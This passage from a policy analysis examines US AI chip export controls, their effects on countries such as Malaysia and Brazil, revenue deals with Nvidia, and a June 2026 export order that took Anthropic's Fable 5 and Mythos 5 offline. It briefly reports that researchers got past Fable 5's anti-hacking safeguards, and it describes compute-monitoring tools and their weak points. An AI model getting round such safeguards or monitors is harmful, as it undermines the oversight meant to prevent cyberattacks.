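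The limits depended on where an operator had its head office as well as where it put its chips. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could have placed 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the ordinary quota for the whole country.

### The objections of allies, Nvidia and Oracle

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, although companies trade freely across the EU's internal borders. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy American chips without limits. The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, which are NATO allies, so the tiers did not simply follow military alliances.

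Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, since it restricted technology already common in gaming computers and ordinary data centers. Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck warned that foreign customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia in 2024, and the 7 percent limit would have constrained it more than Amazon or Microsoft because it is smaller. But Chinese suppliers could not have come close to matching Nvidia's output in 2025, since even in 2026 Huawei produced less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

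In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie criticize the rule for sorting countries by their alliances and their place in supply chains, without evidence that a particular buyer was likely to turn AI into a weapon. That is true of the quotas, but the route for validated end users did consider a buyer's conduct.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS did not formally rescind most of it, including the control on exporting model weights, until November 2026. In the meantime, companies could not be sure whether some of its provisions, which had restated earlier guidance, still applied.

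### Five countries and an American exemption

The rule that replaced it has no worldwide tiers, but it still distinguishes among countries. It restores the older license requirements for China and several dozen other countries that BIS groups together for security reasons, and it adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. BIS issued the rule without first seeking public comment, so the five countries had no formal chance to dispute that judgment beforehand.

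An exporter does not need this license to ship to a company in one of the five countries if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. The table compares how the two rules would have applied to orders for 20,000 H100s, assuming that the buyers outside China have no Chinese customers.

| Buyer and location | Under the Diffusion Rule | Since November 2026 |
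| --- | --- | --- |
| German company in Germany | No individual license | No license |
| Polish company in Poland | License and national quota, or validated status | No license |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License and national quota, or validated status | License |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | Universal status, up to 7 percent of its computing power | No license, but the exporter must report |
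| Chinese company in China | Presumed refusal | License, decided case by case |

Poland gained from the change, while Malaysia still faces restrictions. European and Japanese cloud companies lost the chance the Diffusion Rule gave them to apply for the same universal status as Amazon. A French company, unlike Amazon, now needs a license to get chips for a data center in Singapore.

The exemption could favor American cloud companies even if BIS eventually approves every application. Suppose an Indonesian bank wants to rent 500 H100s and gets offers from a local provider and an American one. The local provider can't promise a delivery date until it gets a license, and its lenders may not release money until then. The American provider can order the chips immediately. Once the bank has moved its data and software to the American service, switching providers is expensive, so the local provider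 could lose the customer for years because of a few months' delay.

The exemption makes sense for enforcement, because an American parent has executives and assets that US courts can reach, so BIS can punish it much more easily than a new company in Jakarta. American companies are also still subject to the remote-access rule's limit on serving Chinese customers. But the location of a company's head office is only a rough sign of its reliability. An established Japanese cloud company might be a safer customer than a small American one with unknown investors.

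License decisions could show whether the exemption mainly serves enforcement or American business. If BIS quickly approved local operators with good security and known customers, the enforcement explanation would look stronger. It would support the critics if those operators faced long delays while American companies expanded nearby.

### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments has openly defied the rule. Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, has the most at stake. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He added, "We cannot simply accuse," and said Malaysia had received no evidence that data-center tenants there had illegally re-exported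 chips.

Two weeks later, Johari asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that his officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of the customers. So Malaysia had to police chips on its own territory but relied on a foreign government to learn who had them.

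Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition required American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The November rule instead concerns chips going into data centers, so he may have been describing a separate term in trade negotiations.

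Singapore's government defended the country's reputation as a business hub and said it did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. But the home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro.

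Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared and would look more closely at data centers because it did not want to become a transshipment hub. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) also describes an Indonesian raid on a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in the year, part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. Officials found unused server racks without their chips, which suggested that nobody had installed the chips there. Together with the trade statistics that SemiAnalysis examined, the raid makes it reasonable to suspect diversion through Indonesia.

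There is less evidence about Brazil. President Lula's government said it was assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the rule is not an embargo but could affect a planned government supercomputer and the private data centers Brazil is trying to attract through its Redata incentive scheme.

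The Brazilian Report, in *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), complains that the rule never explains why Brazil is on the list and suspects the reason is a project in the port of Pecém. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has a data center in Ceará, the state that includes Pecém. Souza, in *Data center no Brasil*, cites this data center to explain Washington's interest in who uses chips in Brazil.

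If that is the reason, listing the whole country is too broad a response. The license requirement also covers Brazilian universities and hospitals with no Chinese customers, and the remote-access rule already covers large data centers that serve ByteDance anywhere in the world. BIS could reply that the remote-access rule applies only when a supplier knows who will use the chips, while a country license lets officials check before the chips ship.

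### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

Most countries, unlike Malaysia, have no chips to keep track of. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), by Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins, was the first attempt to map which countries could govern AI through the computing power on their territory.

"Compute North vs. Compute South" is a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies rent out computing power. A cloud region is a group of data centers where customers can choose to run their work. For each region, the paper records whether customers could rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI uses, and which types. It sorts countries into three groups. Compute North countries host chips powerful enough to be relevant to training advanced models. Compute South countries host chips better suited to running existing models. Compute Desert countries host no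 GPUs in these public clouds.

A later count by Oxford researchers, which The New York Times reported in June 2025, covered nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies. It found AI data centers in only 32 of the world's countries, or about 16 percent. American companies ran 87 of these data centers, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. So a country can host an AI data center without having a company of its own that runs one.

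These counts show where customers can rent chips but not how many chips each place has. A region with a hundred GPUs counts the same as one with a hundred thousand. The counts also leave out government supercomputers and private clusters, such as those a company uses only for its own models. A country in the Compute Desert may therefore have some AI chips, though probably not many.

The location of data centers matters because compute governance depends on jurisdiction. If a government in the Compute Desert required safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, it could not inspect the training runs, which would take place abroad. Nor could it order a data center to report the customer or cut off the power. A Compute South country could do these things to a service running a model on its territory, but not to the company that trained the model elsewhere.

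A country without chips could still regulate sales to its own citizens, as the EU does with models trained in California. That works for the EU because few companies want to lose a market of about 450 million people. But a developer might withdraw from a small country because it would lose little revenue there, and the country's citizens would then lose the service.

Malaysia's request for importers' names shows that having chips is not enough either. Malaysia could fix part of that problem by requiring every data center to register its chips and large customers. Cloud companies already keep billing and hardware records, and electricity meters can reveal a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates both sources as usable now, at least for coarse monitoring. Even with a registry, Malaysia could not prevent a US license decision from stopping the next shipment.

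### Selling the American AI stack

The US government also promotes American AI abroad. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages covering the whole AI stack: chips and data centers, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health and farming. Each proposal names its target countries. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans, and loan guarantees. Every package must comply with export controls.

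A foreign buyer might welcome such a package because it would get a working system and perhaps cheaper financing, and could avoid negotiating with a different supplier for every layer. But its data, software and staff training would all come to depend on the same group of American companies. By Hirschman's reasoning, the more layers a country would have to replace at once, the more influence the supplier's government gains.

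Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the earlier denial of chips and the later promotion of American AI abroad came from the same search for profit. The essay draws on John A. Hobson, a British critic of empire, who argued around 1900 that industrialists and financiers supported conquest because they needed foreign outlets for their capital. In 2025, four American technology companies were spending $320 billion, mostly on AI infrastructure, while most people used free versions of AI products and businesses were reluctant to pay. On this account, chip controls suited American companies as long as they protected the companies' advantage. Once the controls cost them more than that protection earned, the companies pressed to sell their technology everywhere.

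The essay's second claim is that poorer countries that buy into an American or Chinese AI stack mostly get leased access. China, by contrast, once used foreign technology to train its own experts, start its own companies and move on to more valuable work. Replacing AI that is built into public services or defense is expensive, so the supplier can later charge high prices and collect valuable data. The essay describes the Diffusion Rule's tiers as an earlier attempt to mark out American zones of influence.

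The essay quotes Lutnick as saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to the essay, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy Nvidia's H20. China could refuse because it had its own chip industry, but Kenya would find it much harder to do so.

The November 2026 rule only partly fits this theory. It protects American cloud companies from some foreign competition, as the theory predicts, but it hurts Nvidia, the most valuable supplier in the stack, whose partners had to stop shipments to several countries. The essay itself describes a split between security officials, who want to deny China technology, and business leaders, who want to sell it. The rule looks more like a bargain between those two groups than a single plan to expand American capital.

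The essay's account of weak demand is also out of date. It cited a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one in ten American companies used AI to produce goods or services. By December 2026, Fortune was reporting Census figures in which a quarter of businesses used AI, though the two surveys may not have asked the same question. If AI companies can sell more at home, they have less need for captive markets abroad.

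The claim about leased access is stronger, but the essay goes too far when it says that open-weight models don't change the situation. A Kenyan company that has downloaded a model can modify it and keep using it even if the developer or a foreign government objects. A government can cut off access to a model that runs on someone else's servers, as happened to foreign users of some American models in June 2026. The Kenyan company would still have to buy or rent chips to run its downloaded model.

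### Do the controls cause underdevelopment?

Gupta and Reddie write that, for the Global South, a policy of security through scarcity means "enforced technological underdevelopment". In their view, it forces poorer countries to rely on software and computing power from the Global North. They argue that it also fails to address a more immediate danger to these countries' citizens, the surveillance systems that foreign companies sell to African, Southeast Asian and Latin American states. These systems need far less computing power than a frontier model.

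The timing of the controls doesn't support the claim about underdevelopment for most of the Compute Desert. Before 2025, Kenya, Ghana and Peru could import H100s without a US license. The Diffusion Rule would have limited them, but BIS never enforced it, and none of the three is on the November 2026 list. Yet only 32 countries had AI data centers in the 2025 count. The controls can't be the main reason that countries free to buy the chips had so few data centers.

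Capital is a more likely reason. At roughly $30,000 per H100, a middle-tier country's whole quota would have cost $1.5 billion, before servers, buildings and cooling. Lenders charge poorer countries higher interest, and AI chips lose value within a few years, so a data center there has to earn more each month than the same one in Texas.

Electricity is another obstacle. Fifty thousand H100s, at 1.25 kilowatts each, draw about 62 megawatts around the clock, excluding cooling. That would be a modest addition to Brazil's grid but a large one in many African countries. Roughly 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. A data center also has to pay for its own generators where the grid often fails.

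Skills are harder to measure. A large cluster needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together and people who can turn its output into something local hospitals or factories will pay for. The Phenomenal World essay reports that Brazil's efforts to spread AI have largely disappointed in creating jobs and raising productivity. Brazil could buy advanced chips freely at the time, so chip supply was probably not the main constraint.

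Controls matter much more in countries that have already overcome these obstacles. Malaysia had investors, land, power and nearly $100 billion of projects, so a missing license can now be what stops a data center from opening. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the crackdown could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data-center boom. Even there, lost investment is not the same as lost development, because a data center where a Chinese company rents chips from a Singaporean operator brings Malaysia construction work, taxes and some skilled jobs but doesn't necessarily teach Malaysian companies to build AI.

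The controls may also affect countries they don't formally cover. A bank that has seen five countries added to the list without warning might charge more for a loan in the Philippines or Chile, or investors might move to those countries because they are not listed. Comparing data-center investment in the five listed countries with investment in similar unlisted ones over the next few years would help separate these effects. If investment moves to the Philippines or Chile, the controls will mainly have changed which developing countries get data centers. If it moves to the United States, or if local operators in the listed countries shrink while American ones grow, Gupta and Reddie's claim that the controls create dependence will look much stronger.

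## How controls enlarge government discretion and surveillance

When companies badly want a license, officials can ask for something in return. Since 2025, the US government has asked Nvidia for a share of its chip sales to China, used export law to take two American AI models off the market, and warned AI companies that it could use that law on them again. Enforcing controls also requires information about who is computing and sometimes what they are computing. Critics fear officials will use the licenses and the information for purposes Congress never approved.

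### Why a licensing power stretches

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports to protect national security and advance foreign policy. Congress kept these terms broad because nobody can list in advance every technology an adversary might want. But almost any important technology has some bearing on national security, so the terms exclude very little. Their breadth also makes it easy for the aim of a control to drift, which Gupta and Reddie argue happened with compute rules.

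BIS can publish a rule that applies to everyone, or it can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a license for a particular export. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. There are good reasons for speed and privacy, since a public rule can take months, which gives a buyer time to stock up, and a license application may contain trade secrets. But the privacy also keeps outsiders from checking whether BIS treats similar companies alike.

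Courts provide only a weak check on export-control decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily or skipping public comment. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. A company that will soon need another license also has a reason not to sue.

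Officials also have discretion not to act. By mid-July 2026, BIS had not added an organization to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Meanwhile, it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

### A share of Nvidia's sales to China

The government eased its April 2025 restriction on the H20 that summer, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue, according to *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026).

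The deal was largely informal. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that the government had an "expectation" of 15 percent of H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it, as Fortune (2025) reported. A regulation would have faced legal obstacles because the Constitution forbids taxes on goods exported from any state, and the 2018 act forbids the government to charge a fee for a license application. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, later told lawmakers he had informed the administration that Nvidia would not pay because he saw no legal basis for the payment, according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026).

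There was little revenue to share. Paoli (2025) reports in *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street’s sky-high expectations* that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter before Kress spoke. Beijing soon began telling companies not to buy them. Neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have published any payment under the 15 percent deal.

Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, negotiated the terms of H200 sales to China in person. Huang told House investigators in December 2026 that Trump first asked for 50 percent of the proceeds and that they settled on 25 after Huang offered 15. He called the demand unusual but said Nvidia would comply if the government adopted the rule through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026).

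In January 2026, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The White House (2026) named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and exempted imports for some domestic purposes. *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (Axios, 2026) called the tariff largely a condition for sending the chips to China. According to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat who described the testimony of Nvidia's top lawyer, Teter, to reporters, linked the tariff to Teter's earlier warning that a direct payment had no legal basis.

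BIS requires H200s bound for China to be tested in a laboratory in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country and become subject to an American tariff that would not normally affect them. The test serves a security purpose by confirming that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows, but it also allows the government to collect the tariff.

The government has collected much less than it would if all the approved chips were sold. BIS approved sales of nearly 580,000 H200s. At $30,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, they would be worth $17.4 billion, and a 25 percent tariff would bring in about $4.4 billion. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments so far were "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in one quarter. If the tariff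 applied to the full value of those sales, the government received about $600 million.

The administration defends the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", a phrase Huang attributed to Trump. It argues that American companies earn money, Chinese developers keep using American technology, and taxpayers get a share. A tariff can also slightly serve the purpose of the controls, because if Nvidia passes on the whole 25 percent, a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets a fifth fewer chips.

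Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected to the H20 deal. "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either," he told the Associated Press. His objection is hard to answer on the law's own terms. If the H200 would help China's army too much, a payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce the danger, and if it wouldn't, the government has no security reason to demand the payment. The 25 percent tariff at least has a published legal basis and applies to AMD too. But once licenses bring in money, officials have a reason to approve them that is unrelated to risk.

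### The letter that switched off two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its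 users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts David Sacks's fuller version of the government's case. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law as a last resort when the company refused.

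Anthropic's account is very different. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also by Anthropic, reports that the company repeated the work with weaker models and that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

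Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some evidence from the government's side supports it. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that some officials came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) nevertheless finds a factual basis for the government's judgment of risk, given what was publicly known about the models' hacking abilities. It objects to the scope of the order, because requiring a license for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, had no precedent.

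### Was using the model an export?

The legal question is what, if anything, crosses a border when someone in Canada queries a model in an American data center. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the weights stay in the data center.

Under export law, an American company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer who can copy a model's weights has probably received the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of the model has not, because BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that distillation lets users recover some of the model's abilities from its answers. But people can also recover source code from a finished program, and the regulations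 still don't treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that the model's answers are themselves the controlled technology because they may contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This theory fits the law better, but it mainly supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

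The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, although the letter applied to people from all countries. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republicans and two Democrats in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions. They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had judged other companies' models by the same standard. They also asked whether it had followed the steps the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology, including consultation between agencies and public notice. Kessler later told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

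No court has ruled on the government's reading of the law. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). An order that lasts 18 days can do a lot of damage and still end before a judge rules on it, so the government can use the same reading again.

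### How the order ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). On June 30, he withdrew the license requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

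Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, dedicated staff for joint research and a "significant compute allocation". Some of these commitments continued work already under way, and there is no evidence that officials demanded them as a condition of lifting the order. But a company that needs the government's permission for its main product cannot easily refuse such requests.

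In March, the Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. This makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration soon extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which doesn't fit a campaign against one company. Because the process was secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials acted from fear of hackers, anger at Anthropic or both.

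### What allies learned

European politicians of nearly every party described the order as a "kill switch". A European Commission spokesperson said it further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disputes that Washington was aiming at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans. When it refused, they had no obvious law for ordering a product offline at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug. Export law was available immediately, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners.

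This explanation is convincing about motive, but it also shows how far officials stretched the law. They used a power over foreigners to do something at home that Congress had not clearly authorized. Nationality was also a poor measure of danger, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital's network but not an American criminal.

Suppliers elsewhere took advantage. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. Japan's Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these announcements as responses to American policy. The advertising probably was a response, but leading models take so long to train that the companies must have built the products already. Contracts would be better evidence of lost trust, for instance if European banks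 or ministries moved work from American models to ones they can run themselves.

In early July, after the order was lifted, it was still unclear when and how allied countries would get Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). An ally could reasonably conclude that its access to the best American models depended on private talks between a company and a few officials in Washington.

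### Export controls as a threat

An executive order of June 2, 2026, had already told agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company take part, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

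Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took much the same view in October. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that has told AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). When an interviewer from The Information asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, Michael said they were, and cited past limits on encryption and on foreigners' use of technology. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) also reports that, by his account, Anthropic refused to withdraw a compromised model in June and was under export controls within two hours.

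Michael argues that the government needs a way to act quickly because a model with broken safeguards can do harm quickly. He doubts that companies should be trusted to police themselves, and he is suspicious of those that ask for regulation. An agency that could only make requests would indeed be powerless against a reckless company. CEPA, a Washington research institute that criticized the June order, also accepts that a voluntary framework may need coercive tools behind it.

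But The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes a threat against labs that don't cooperate, and a company may fail to cooperate without exporting anything dangerous, such as by disputing a test result or refusing to sell to the Pentagon. Michael did not say he would use export controls in those cases, but nothing in the procedure would clearly stop him from urging the Commerce Department, which would make the decision, to impose them. A threat can also work without a formal order, and then a court has nothing to review.

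### The encryption precedent

For much of the 1990s, the United States licensed exports of strong encryption under the same system as weapons, though Americans could use it freely at home. The controls were meant to let intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages, and they led companies to sell weaker versions abroad. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, breakable keys.

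Officials also used encryption licenses as leverage. From the end of 1996, a company could export somewhat stronger products for two years if it promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's keys. The licenses covered sales to foreign customers, but the condition would also have shaped the products Americans bought.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a license. He sued, arguing that code is speech. In 1999, a federal appeals court agreed that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The judges objected that it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the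 rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. That year, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export controls in those years, says that strict American controls on encryption and other technologies sent buyers to other suppliers and encouraged other countries to develop alternatives. But he doesn't think free export is safe either, because American technology would inevitably reach China and Russia.

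The comparison with encryption works best for open-weight models. A company that publishes weights makes a file public, as Bernstein wanted to do, and no government can recall the copies. The free-speech claim is still weaker than Bernstein's, because he wrote a program that other mathematicians could read and learn from, while nobody writes a model's billions of weights by hand and hardly anyone can read an idea in them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

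Controls on a model like Fable 5, which runs on its owner's servers, should worry critics more than the encryption controls did. The encryption controls failed partly because software was so easy to copy, while the June order worked within hours because users had no copy to keep. The speech at stake is also different, since it consists of the model's answers and the users' wish to read them, which is more like using a library than publishing a program. Legion LegalTech argued along these lines that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which the president's emergency powers don't cover. The 2018 export act has no equivalent exception, though BIS's regulations do exempt published software.

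The harms from encryption and AI also differ. Strong encryption mainly protects people, and the government complained that it protected the wrong people too. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help an attacker break into them. That gives the government a better reason to act than it had in the 1990s, but it doesn't make secret orders to single companies any easier to check.

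### What the monitoring tools collect

The June order would have required a lot of surveillance if it had lasted. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to determine the nationality of everyone who used its models. It was already keeping Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Reddie observes that governments are moving from controlling things to controlling how they are used, which makes companies watch their customers and judge their intentions.

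Chip controls require other kinds of information. The table combines the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* with registries and location verification, two tools that governments and chipmakers discuss for tracking exports.

| Tool | What it collects | Who sees it first | How mature it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Serial numbers, owners, sites and transfers | The regulator | Ordinary record-keeping, but it needs every owner to report |
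| Customer checks | Identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose | The cloud company | Feasible soon; sharing between companies is the hard part |
| Billing records | Chip types, hours of use and network traffic | The cloud company | In use |
| Workload classification | Patterns in power, network, processor and memory use | The cloud company | Works with cooperative customers |
| Power monitoring | A building's electricity use | The utility | In use, but imprecise |
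| Location verification | A chip's identity and its distance from known servers | Whoever runs the servers | Early commercial software |
| On-chip metering | The number of operations a chip performs | Whoever issues the chip's license | No working prototype |

Companies already collect most of the information that compute controls require, so privacy depends mainly on what they must pass on to the government. Customer checks that record why a newspaper or an opposition party rents computing power could reveal a great deal, while a registry of a hundred thousand chips in a warehouse reveals little about anyone.

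Workload classification looks more exact than it is. Classifiers have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose that a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs, that 100 of them are AI training, and that the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds:

correct alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

More than four in five alarms would be false, set off by work such as weather forecasting or drug simulation, and an investigator would have to look into each one. Even a correct alarm shows only that someone is training a model, which is usually harmless. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who want to hide what they are doing.

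Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures the time until the reply. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = 300 km × milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from it. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. This method can often show whether a chip is in the right part of the world without revealing its street address or anything about the computations it runs. Nvidia announced optional software for locating its chips in December 2025.

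The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on controlled AI chips before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Supporters can point to Megaspeed, where Nvidia relied on inspections and still could not be sure where its chips had gone. Nvidia has argued against building kill switches and back doors into chips because hackers and hostile governments might use them. That is a strong argument against a remote off switch but a weaker one against a location check, which doesn't need to control the chip. Buyers abroad may still not trust an American company to limit itself to checking location. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20.

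On-chip metering would extend government control the furthest. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which together would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block would hold an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new license when the allowance ran out. Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and it would take about four more years to become widespread.

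### Privacy and the power to refuse

David Schneider-Joseph, an expert on AI workloads who had a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, thinks strict versions of this system could be worse than the danger they address. He rejects the comparison with uranium that Belfield and others draw, because uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can guard it without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so someone would have to monitor every use to stop only the dangerous ones.

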